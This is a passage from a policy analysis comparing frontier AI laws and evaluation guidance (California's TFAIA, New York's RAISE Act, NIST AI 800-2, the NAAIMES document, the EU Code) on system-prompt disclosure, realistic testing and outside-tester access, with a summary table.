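California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to disclose system prompts, test the deployed configuration or give outsiders access to it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and has no specific rule on system prompts.

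Technical standards could supply details that the laws leave out, such as which settings a test report should state. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part, took comments until 31 March 2026 on draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

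Government institutes have also worked on shared practices through an international network, NAAIMES. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of agents, although configuration matters a great deal in both. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to NIST's draft, a METR protocol and other sources for further advice on matters such as harness and test environment design.

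| Rule | Who must comply | System prompt | Realistic tests | Outside testers | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | To the AI Office | Must match expected use | Prompt and model access "as appropriate", with exemptions | Fines, if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| M-26-04 | US agencies, and vendors through contracts | To the agency, if it asks | No set configuration | No right of access | Possible loss of the contract |
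| Department of Energy clause | Contractors that supply AI | Description on request | Checks before use and each year | No right of access | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| California's law | Large frontier developers | No duty | No set configuration | Must report their involvement, but no right of access | Up to $1 million per violation |
| NIST draft and NAAIMES document | Nobody; both are voluntary | No duty | Advice only | No right of access | None |
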